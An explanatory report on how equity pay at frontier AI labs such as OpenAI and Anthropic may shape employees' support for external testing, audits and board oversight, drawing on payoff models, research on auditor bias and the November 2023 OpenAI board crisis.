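# Employee Equity and Independent Scrutiny of AI Labs

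## What AI lab employees own and what independent scrutiny is

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They pay their staff partly in equity, which means an ownership stake in the company or a claim on its future profits. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 employees, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That is about six times what Google's staff received when Google went public, after adjusting for inflation.

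Writers on AI governance often name these same employees as one of the forces that push labs to let outsiders test their models. People who can build the models are scarce, many of them worry about what the models could do, and a lab that ignores them may lose them to a rival. But an outside test can delay a launch or lead to bad press, which can lower the value of the equity held by the employees who asked for it. The question is whether owning equity makes employees push less for outside testing, and by how much.

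### From grant to sale

Start-ups pay in equity mostly because they have little else to offer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that people with scarce skills can demand high pay, but a young company rarely has the cash, and banks hesitate to lend to a business that may fail. So the company offers a share of the profits it hopes to make later. OpenAI no longer lacks investors, and Fore attributes the company's current grants to retention, since rivals keep trying to hire its employees.

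An equity grant can take several forms. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over shares once certain conditions are met, usually that the employee stays long enough. Employees earn either kind over time, commonly four years, on a vesting schedule, and those who leave early normally lose whatever has not vested. Many companies add a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) reported that OpenAI dropped its cliff in December 2025, so new staff start earning equity at once.

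Employees cannot sell vested equity in a private company on an exchange. They usually have to wait for a tender offer or a stock market listing to turn it into cash. A tender offer is an organised sale in which employees may sell to investors, or back to the company, at a set price.

Tender offers come with rules, and the employee doesn't write them. In December 2024 the Japanese investment group SoftBank offered OpenAI staff $210 a share. According to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees*, only people who had received their grants more than two years earlier could take part, nobody could sell more than $10 million worth, and current employees came ahead of former ones if too many wanted to sell. (Goldman calls the holdings stock. At the time they were claims on profits, of a kind peculiar to OpenAI.)

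Suppose an employee joined with 10,000 units that vest evenly over four years. After one year she has earned 2,500 units, worth $525,000 at SoftBank's price, but the two-year rule stops her from selling any. If she resigns then, she gives up the other 7,500. After three years she has earned 7,500 and could sell all of them for $1,575,000, but only if an offer is open. Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that an earlier OpenAI sale took months to arrange and grew out of a process that began alongside the company's talks with Microsoft about raising billions. An employee's chance to sell can therefore depend on investors' view of the company at the time.

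A listing lets shareholders sell on a public market, but employees and other insiders usually face a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell some or all of their shares. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 with a staggered lock-up. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports, based on the prospectus, that directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees, excluding the founders, could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Further batches, including some shares held by outside investors, can be sold from 15 December onwards and then after each earnings report over the following year.

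### What staff hold at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no owners and no shares to give anyone. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit. OpenAI described this as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and said the structure would help it attract staff with "startup-like equity". The cap for some investors, including Microsoft, could be as high as 100 times their investment. The limit for staff is less clear. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* traces how OpenAI negotiated later caps with individual investors but leaves the employees' terms unresolved.

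OpenAI gave employees profit participation units, or PPUs. *OpenAI isn't selling equity* (Raines, 2024) explains the arrangement, drawing on the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi. A PPU entitled its holder to a percentage of future profits but conveyed no ownership of the company. Units vested at 25% a year and, unlike options, required no payment from the employee. Because there were no profits to share, OpenAI valued the units in its job offers at the price investors had paid in the most recent tender offer. If the company never made a profit and a holder never found a buyer, the holder would get nothing.

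That arrangement ended on 28 October 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in a May letter, quoted in Latsonas's *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026), that the company was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have yet to define what that balance requires. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every holder now has the same ordinary stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% at the changeover, worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of roughly $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft held about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI does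 not break that figure down, so the staff's share is not public. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), by the wealth adviser Aspiriant, says that clients' PPUs have become common stock and that newer grants are often restricted stock units.

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer and has a more unusual share structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing, describes five classes of shares. The two that matter most for staff are Class A, the ordinary voting shares that the public can also buy, and Class E, which goes only to employees other than the co-founders. Class E shares have no economic value and carry votes on a few limited matters. Employees' financial stake is in Class A shares and in the options and restricted stock units that turn into shares. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders 50.1%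 of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another single share that lets them choose a majority of the board.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, classes as a traditional for-profit corporation, and its staff receive Alphabet stock units. Alphabet is publicly traded, so employees can generally sell their shares soon after vesting without waiting for a tender offer. Because Alphabet also has search, advertising and cloud businesses, a bad test result for one AI model should affect their savings much less than the same result would at OpenAI.

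### Who does the scrutinising, and what it can cost

Independent scrutiny means examination of a lab or its models by people the lab's management does not control. This definition excludes much of what labs call oversight. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, for example, may do careful work, but it isn't independent. It assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or his designee then decides whether to release the model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

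Independent directors, who are board members from outside the management team, can do the most damage to a share price because they can dismiss the chief executive or stop a product. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds, a power that Stokel-Walker traces to an agreement with California's attorney general. Anthropic's trust has a less direct role. It picks four of the seven directors, and the prospectus does not make clear who would make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model.

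OpenAI and Anthropic have both worried about overseers with money at stake. TechCrunch reported that under OpenAI's 2019 rules, only board members without a financial interest could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Anthropic wants its trustees to be "financially disinterested", apparently for the same reason. Overseers who own no shares may still be swayed by the prospect of profit. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

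Nobody applies such a rule to employees, and at Anthropic this could matter formally as well as informally. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the special employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, employees with large holdings of Anthropic stock help decide whether to overrule trustees chosen partly because they hold none.

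External testing is narrower. An outside organisation tries to find out, usually before release, what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether its safeguards hold up under attack. In the ordinary voluntary arrangement, the lab invites the testers, gives them access and agrees what they may publish. The testers cannot stop a release, but their work can delay it, and a poor result can damage the lab's reputation if it gets out. A bad enough result could also persuade directors or a regulator to block the release, so how much a test can hurt the lab depends partly on who else reads the result.

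Unlike a model test, an audit examines the company. Auditors review records and interview people to see whether the lab followed its own safety policy or the law. This work need not delay any particular product. The danger for the lab is a written finding that it broke its promises, which customers will read and a plaintiff's lawyer can use. The fixes an auditor demands can then slow the next release.

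Regulators are public bodies with legal powers, so their scrutiny does not depend on a lab's invitation. OpenAI's restructuring shows that they can obtain changes from a lab without examining its models. Latsonas recounts that the attorneys general of California and Delaware raised the possibility of blocking the restructuring, and that the talks went on for nearly a year. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, acknowledged in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the company made several changes as a result. Staff had a direct interest in the outcome because the restructuring turned their profit units into ordinary stock.

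The drawbacks of each kind of scrutiny differ enough that a person can sensibly want one kind and oppose another. An engineer might welcome outside testers, who find faults she would like to fix, and still think that a handful of part-time directors should not be able to shut the product down. Companies make similar distinctions. Mowshowitz interprets the Anthropic filing to mean that the company will host evaluators inside its offices but will not slow its research unless the whole industry does. In the best-known case of staff turning on their overseers, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter in November 2023 threatening to leave after the board fired Altman. The letter is therefore evidence of how staff viewed independent directors, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of external testing.

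### The claim under test

The claim is that pressure from employees, and from the market for their skills, drives labs to commission external testing. The reasoning is that researchers want to work somewhere they consider responsible and have other offers, so a lab that pays for credible outside tests will find it easier to hire and keep them. Equity could undermine this in three ways. First, staff could act together against a check that threatens the value of their shares, using the same bargaining power that was supposed to produce the testing. Second, an employee who thinks a model needs outside testing could keep quiet because speaking up might cost her the equity or the chance to sell it. Third, owning equity could bias what employees believe, so that someone with most of her wealth in the company sincerely comes to think that its models are safe enough and that outside tests would add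 little. Collective resistance leaves evidence such as letters and votes, and people who kept silent sometimes explain why after they leave. Biased belief is the hardest to detect because the person who has it will honestly report that money didn't influence her.

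## How a shareholding changes an employee's interest in outside checks

Owning shares gives an employee a reason to dislike an outside test, but also a reason to want one, because a disaster that the test could have prevented would cost her much more than the test would. Which reason is stronger depends on a few quantities.

### What a test is worth to a shareholder

Suppose an employee's stake is worth W dollars, and her lab is deciding whether to let outsiders test a model before release. Let p be the chance that the test finds a problem, and d the fraction by which the company's value then falls. Let q be the chance that the test averts a later disaster, and D the fraction of the company's value that the disaster would have destroyed. On average the test saves her WqD and costs her Wpd, so her expected gain is

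W(qD − pd)

To illustrate with made-up round numbers, let W = $10 million, p = 10%, d = 5%, q = 1% and D = 60%. The expected cost is 10% of 5% of $10 million, or $50,000. The expected saving is 1% of 60% of $10 million, or $60,000. If she holds all her shares throughout, the test leaves her $10,000 better off on average.

Suppose she can sell 45% of her shares after the test result comes out but before the disaster could strike. She still bears the full $50,000, because she owned all her shares when the result came out. But a disaster can hurt only the 55% she has kept, so the expected saving drops to $33,000 and the test costs her $17,000 overall. This assumes that buyers don't already pay less because they suspect a disaster is coming. With these numbers, selling more than a sixth of her stake gives her a financial reason to oppose the test.

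The sale causes trouble when it falls between the test and the disaster, so its timing matters more than its size. If she sells the same 45% before the test, the cost and the saving both shrink in proportion, and she still gains $5,500.

Multiplying W by ten multiplies her gain or loss by ten but doesn't change its sign, so a rich employee and a poor one should be on the same side if money is all they care about. The chance of finding a problem, p, doesn't change the sign either. A test can only avert a disaster by finding something, so q equals p times the share of findings that would otherwise have ended in disaster. She gains if that share is bigger than d/D. In the example the share is one in ten and d/D is one in twelve, so she is only just in favour. She would oppose testers who raised many minor alarms, each of them bad for the share price, even if they also caught every serious danger.

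### What the calculation leaves out

The formula includes only her own money. A disaster at a frontier lab could hurt many people who own no shares in it, and the formula leaves out their losses.

Most people give some weight to the safety of strangers. Suppose the employee would pay $20,000 of her own money for the chance that the test protects them. She would then back the test even after selling 45% of her shares, because it would cost her only $17,000. But if her stake were $100 million, the test would cost her $170,000, and she would no longer back it. The size of a stake therefore matters when an employee's financial interest conflicts with her conscience.

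Concern for reputation could make an employee more or less interested in outside checks. A researcher may not want to be known for working at a lab that caused a disaster, but she also has to get along with the colleagues whose launch she wants to delay.

The formula also assumes that her choice decides whether the test happens, which it almost never does. If adding her name to a petition raises the chance of a test by one in a thousand, the $10,000 gain is worth $10 to her and the $17,000 loss is worth $17. Both sums are too small to influence her. But she alone bears the risk of speaking up. If she has $2 million of unvested equity and a 1% chance of being fired for signing, her expected loss is $20,000. On these numbers, a selfish employee has little reason to campaign for or against testing and a much better reason to stay quiet.

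### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales also use one person's small influence to explain how a company can end up ignoring other people even though its owners care about them. They assume that investors put some weight on doing the right thing, but only when they feel responsible for what happens.

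In their example, a company can make $100 of profit cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage. Each shareholder weighs that damage by a number between 0, meaning she ignores it, and 1, meaning she treats it as her own loss. The clean option gives up $50 of profit to avoid $60 of damage, so she votes for it if her number is above 5/6.

Suppose most shareholders would vote against polluting, so the market expects a clean company and values it at $100. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 to anyone who sells, and announces that if he gets a majority he will force the others out at $110. If the bid fails, a small shareholder who sold can buy back in at $100. If it succeeds, she gets $120 instead of $110. Her few shares almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so she barely feels responsible for the pollution that follows. She sells, and so does everyone else, including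 the majority who would have voted against the bidder. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift.

The same person behaves differently in a vote. Her vote matters only when it is decisive, so she votes as if the outcome were up to her. ProMarket, a publication that covered the paper, links this to moral philosophy, since the drift follows if shareholders judge an act only by its consequences. A follower of Kant, who asks what would happen if everybody acted as she does, would have a reason to refuse the $120.

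Companies do not drift towards good behaviour in the same way. Someone who bought the dirty company for $150 and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100, and each well-meaning investor would prefer someone else to take the $50 loss.

Hart and Zingales think the drift may be weaker than it once was. Delaware's courts have made two-price bids very difficult, and a takeover defence called a poison pill forces a bidder to hold what amounts to a vote. They believe some pressure remains because many directors think, wrongly in their view, that the law obliges them to maximise the share price. Five years later, in *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) observed that shareholders were sometimes pushing companies to do things that might lower the companies' market value, so owning shares doesn't stop everyone from caring about other things.

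The takeover story doesn't fit the frontier labs well, because the control arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic would block a hostile bidder. But an employee would still feel responsible for her vote and hardly at all for selling her shares. She might vote for external testing in a staff ballot and then, at the next tender offer, sell to an investor who will press for faster launches.

### Staff as superstakeholders

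The Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adopts Hart and Zingales's idea but traces the pressure to employees and suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their missions from shareholders, the group that corporate law scholars usually worry about, by giving power to people who do not answer to investors. But both companies also needed scarce researchers and huge amounts of computing power, so they gave staff and big technology companies a claim on future profits. According to the chapter, these claims brought back the profit motive the companies had tried to keep out.

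These parties have much more leverage than an ordinary shareholder. The company carries on when an investor sells shares, but there may not be much of it left if most of the researchers leave or Microsoft switches off the servers. The chapter calls a party with both this leverage and a large claim on profits a "superstakeholder".

Workers normally have a reason to resist a company that cares only about profit, since it can raise profit by cutting wages and jobs. The chapter argues that AI developers don't have this worry, because other employers are desperate to hire them. So nothing offsets their interest in a higher valuation, and the legal protections all serve shareholders. A board that acts against the valuation then faces opposition from people it cannot replace. The chapter suggests that this is how staff and Microsoft got Altman reinstated in November 2023.

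Employees with shares had a lot of money at risk. According to the chapter, OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. That is an increase of about 176%, not the nearly 300% stated in the chapter.

The argument is weakest on employees' motives. The chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened at OpenAI, and it offers no evidence about what individual employees held or why they acted. Researchers who were hard to replace could have threatened to leave even if they owned no shares, out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board behaved. Showing that equity made the difference would require comparing employees who held a lot of it with similar employees who held little. The chapter also names two superstakeholders acting at once, so even if profit did drive the outcome, it is hard to say how much the staff contributed.

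The chapter's claim about risk is even weaker, because its own premises give shareholders more reason than salaried employees to be careful. The claim is that employees with equity will want riskier and more profitable choices, whereas employees on a plain salary will want stability because a failing company lays people off. But by the chapter's own account, AI developers needn't fear layoffs. A salaried researcher who can find another job within weeks loses very little if her lab collapses, while a colleague with $10 million in shares loses $6 million if their value falls by 60%.

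That holds for plain shares, but options are different. Suppose the shares are worth $100 and an employee has options to buy them at $80. Ignoring the value of waiting to exercise, each option is worth $20. A 5% fall in the share price cuts that to $15, a loss of a quarter, while a 60% fall wipes it out. So for her d is 25% and D is 100%, and a $10 million holding of options loses $150,000 from the same test that gained the shareholder $10,000. This is because holding options instead of shares raises the loss from a bad headline fivefold, but raises the loss from a disaster only from 60% to 100%. Anthropic's staff hold options as well as stock, so two colleagues with equally valuable packages could have opposite interests in the same test.

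Researchers whom a lab can't replace could use the threat of leaving to demand outside testing just as easily as to block it.

### When guardians do too much

The chapter warns that people with money at stake may overpower a lab's overseers. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) agree that this could happen, but they think scholars have overlooked the opposite danger. They examine "mission guardians", people who answer to nobody but themselves and can override investors for the sake of a company's mission, such as OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees. They argue that these guardians may do too much and harm the mission as well as the investors.

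The main case is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to let a board of independent directors who chose their own successors protect the brand's social mission. This arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors and gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

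Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's firing. The directors nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, Altman returned within days, and several of the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety later left to start rival companies. The paper concludes that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, but concedes that the directors' real motives are uncertain and that they may simply have disliked him.

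Two failures at three companies are weak evidence for a general rule, particularly when one of the companies sells ice cream and had twenty calm years before trouble began. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But the argument gives employees a respectable reason to oppose some checks. An employee with no shares could object to a board that might destroy the company and achieve nothing, and outsiders could not tell her apart from a colleague protecting her stake.

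The objection is much weaker against external testing, where d is usually far smaller than when a board fires a chief executive. Anthropic has also limited the danger from its own guardians. According to Fried and Reiter, a super-majority of its stockholders can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it chose, although the company had not published the full details when they wrote. This "kill switch", as they call it, makes the trustees less likely to overreach but more likely to give in to shareholders, some of whom are staff.

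### How a stake can change what people believe

The employee in the model knows the odds, but a real employee has to guess them, and a small error is enough to change her mind. If she puts the chance of averting a disaster at 0.8% when it is really 1%, she will expect a $2,000 loss from the test instead of a $10,000 gain, and she will oppose it in good faith.

Much of the research on this kind of error concerns auditors, who are supposed to judge a company's accounts impartially while the company pays their fees. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that deliberate corruption is rare and that most auditors slant their conclusions without noticing. People look for evidence that supports the answer they want, and look for flaws in evidence that doesn't. The paper calls the gradual form of this bias "moral seduction".

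It gives a four-year example. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, she lets through something slightly worse, partly because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third, she approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, she and the client are covering it up together. At every stage, she would have lost income and goodwill immediately by objecting, while staying silent only risked disgrace later. A lab employee who accepted a thin round of testing for the last model is in a similar position when the next one is ready.

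Accountants have denied that this happens to them. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body, may well have been sincere when he told regulators in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being."

Experiments provide some support for the theory, but less for the part about money. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. They told half that the company under review had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%, although nobody's pay depended on the answer.

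A second experiment added a cash reward for accuracy. Participants acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company, then privately estimated its value. They earned the reward if they came close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $130,000, but it was more than $4 million below the experts' figure.

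The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some got a fixed fee, some got more if their client struck a better deal, and some could hope for further work from the client. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, but it did affect what agents told their clients. Those hoping for more work accepted the client's own figure only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other groups, and most of the changes they proposed made the figure more extreme.

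In this experiment, being on a side was enough to bias people, and adding money had no measurable effect. This suggests that a researcher on a flat salary could be as biased as one with shares, which is a problem for anyone who blames equity for what lab employees believe. But the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, and the sums were a few dollars, so it can't rule out an effect from a stake worth millions. A 2011 laboratory study by Mayraz, described by the economist Roland Bénabou, did find an effect from financial stakes. People who stood to gain from a high future price predicted higher prices than people who stood to gain from a low one, even though accurate predictions earned them money.

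Employees who hold shares may also fear causing a loss themselves. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* gave eighty experienced auditors a hypothetical case and found that they were unintentionally reluctant to warn investors about a struggling client, because the warning might push it into bankruptcy. An employee could similarly hesitate to publish a damaging test result because it might set off a fall in the value of her shares.

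In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) shows how this individual bias could spread through a whole organisation, even if nobody there knows more than anyone else. In his model, people working on a joint project all see the same warning. Each can accept it and stop work, or explain it away, carry on and keep enjoying the prospect of success. If the project is heading for real harm, colleagues who carry on make everybody's prospects worse, which makes the truth more painful to accept and so more tempting to avoid. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Managers' decisions affect their staff more than the reverse, so the denial tends to spread downwards.

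He also works out when a group could go either way. Let h be the chance, before anyone has seen any news, that the news will be good. Let G be the value of carrying on if it is good, B the loss from carrying on if it is bad, and k the share of each person's payoff that depends on what the others do. Shared realism and shared denial can both sustain themselves, for some strength of the pleasure people take in looking forward, when

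(1 − h)(G + B) < kB

If h = 90%, G = 10 and B = 5, the left side is 1.5. If k is 80%, the right side is 4, and the same people with the same warning could settle into either of two self-sustaining states. If k is 20%, the right side is 1, and the group no longer has two such states. Equity raises k because the value of an employee's shares depends almost entirely on what everyone else at the company does.

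Bénabou expects the problem to be worst with new and complex technologies that usually make money but carry a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave or sell. Frontier labs fit the first description well, but their researchers fit the second only in part, since they can get other jobs though they may have to give up unvested equity. This complicates the lesson of the payoff model, because an employee who can sell soon has less money riding on the lab's long-run safety but also less reason to avoid bad news about it.

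The evidence from real companies is suggestive. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock and could have moved the money at almost any time, but most never did. Staff at the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. Bénabou also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely than property lawyers or analysts in other industries to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. They were risking their own money, so they presumably believed what they were telling clients. This doesn't prove that the shares or bonuses created the belief, because people who already had faith in the company would also have held on to its stock.

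The same problem arises before anyone is hired. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that people who doubt the warnings about AI may choose to work at less careful companies that pay more and attach fewer conditions. Equity would strengthen this sorting, because a share in a lab's future is worth more to someone who expects that future to go well. Joining then adds to the bias, since Bénabou notes that people who have committed themselves to a group tend to talk up its prospects to justify their choice. A survey showing that employees with the most equity worry least about their models would therefore not tell us whether the equity had changed their minds. Following the same people before and after a large grant or sale would help more. If sorting explains most of the difference, a lab that replaced all its employees' shares with cash would still have the same optimistic staff.

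## The November 2023 letter at OpenAI and the pending share sale

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, nearly all the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back, and on Tuesday the board gave in. Employees had been a few weeks away from selling some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the firing put that deal in doubt. Protecting that equity may have led staff to side against the board, but they had several other reasons to sign, so it is hard to tell from the letter how much the equity mattered.

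### From the firing to the reinstatement

Four directors made the decision. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner worked elsewhere. Much of the detail about the next five days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and warns that the latest batch is a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims.

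On Thursday evening the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice for interim chief executive, that they would remove Altman. At noon on Friday they told Altman, and published a short post saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, got ten to fifteen minutes' warning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day. He, the head of research and a few others resigned within hours. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

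On Saturday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had an idea. By the evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that the directors discussed a different option, a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

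In a statement on Sunday, quoted by The Verge, the directors defended the firing on the grounds that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Soon afterwards Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reports that the offer extended to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

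In the letter, which appeared on Monday, staff told the directors that they did "not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that firing Altman and Brockman had undermined the company and its mission. They also accused the board of negotiating in bad faith, of being willing to destroy the company, and of giving no evidence for its allegations against Altman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, which they would take "imminently" unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. According to PYMNTS, they added that OpenAI's senior leaders had tried to accommodate the board's concerns.

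Published signature counts differ because people kept signing all day. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported more than 500 of 700 employees on Monday morning. Later that day, the South China Morning Post reported more than 700 of roughly 770. The Irish Times put the count at 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of Monday, and The Verge puts the eventual total above 750. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

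Altman and Microsoft's executives spent much of Tuesday texting about who should sit on a new board. Microsoft had no board seat, but Nadella turned down one name Altman suggested and Scott answered another with "Strong strong no". Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Staff didn't get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman did not regain his until March 2024.

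### Why the threat worked

OpenAI's investors had a great deal of money at stake but almost no power over the board. Most of the venture capital firms had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, which gave them a share of future profits but no control (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). Several looked into suing, and some considered writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to pressure the directors. Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. The directors held out against the investors all weekend, but they couldn't run an AI lab without people who knew how to build AI, which is why *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls the staff superstakeholders.

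Those employees could find work elsewhere. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. Mustafa Suleyman, then running the start-up Inflection, also advertised for them, and one OpenAI investor told The Irish Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Microsoft's offer suited a mass departure better than the others because employees could move together, keep the same boss and continue similar work.

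It also mattered that the employees threatened to leave together. An engineer who resigns alone gives up her unvested equity, and the company replaces her. If almost everyone else is leaving, her equity will be worth little whether or not she stays, so she gives up little by leaving. Each new signature therefore made the threat more believable to both the board and those who had already signed.

Still, the staff's threat was partly a bluff, though more about where they would go than whether they would leave. According to The Irish Times, the directors were at first prepared to find out whether staff would quit. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarises a Business Insider report in which a former employee, still in touch with colleagues, called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Many staff thought Microsoft slow and bureaucratic,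 but according to the same article they were ready to leave and would have preferred other AI start-ups.

Nadella testified in 2026 that he feared employees would "leave en masse", according to The American Bazaar. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk. The directors seem not to have foreseen the revolt. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

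### The $86 billion share sale

When the board fired Altman, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for OpenAI employees' equity. The Information reported that the deal was in its final stages and could have closed as soon as December. The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, and possibly more, on stakes held by employees and other investors. Their price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, almost three times the $29 billion valuation at which investors had bought in April.

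No money had changed hands yet. On Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell said they now expected no sale or a lower price. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Then the board appointed Shear, and on Monday Fortune (2023) described the deal as "as good as dead" without Altman. The South China Morning Post reported that Thrive was pressing ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, and said only that his absence could put the plan at risk. Outside the tender, a private market in which sellers had been offering blocks of OpenAI shares at valuations above $100 billion dried up on the Friday Altman was fired.

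Altman's reinstatement revived the sale within a day or so. The Information reported that the valuation was still $86 billion and that the sale should close the following month. Employees who wanted to sell therefore had a clear financial reason to want him back.

Yet the sale was small next to what staff owned. Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* describes a text that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent while Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the team. Lightcap put the cost of buying out the staff's stakes at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. GeekWire instead describes the $25 billion as the cost of matching pay and unvested equity. If Heath is right, the stakes averaged roughly $32 million per employee, and the planned $1 billion of purchases came to less than 4% of the total.

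Most employees presumably had far less than $32 million. According to Best of AI, which also summarises the Business Insider report, typical equity packages were worth $2 million over four years, on top of base salaries of about $300,000. But for new and old employees alike, losing the December sale would have mattered much less than losing OpenAI.

### What a move to Microsoft would have done to staff equity

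Without its employees, OpenAI would have been unlikely to make profits or attract buyers, so their profit participation units would probably have paid nothing. The research firm SemiAnalysis called the units "now worthless" when Microsoft's offer came out. It guessed that Microsoft would replace them with its own stock, vesting over several years, and that people who had been at OpenAI for a while would get packages of more than $10 million.

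Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of taking on the team at about $25 billion. Employees deciding on Monday whether to sign the letter had much less information. Best of AI says that Microsoft's promise to match their pay was verbal and that some of them doubted it.

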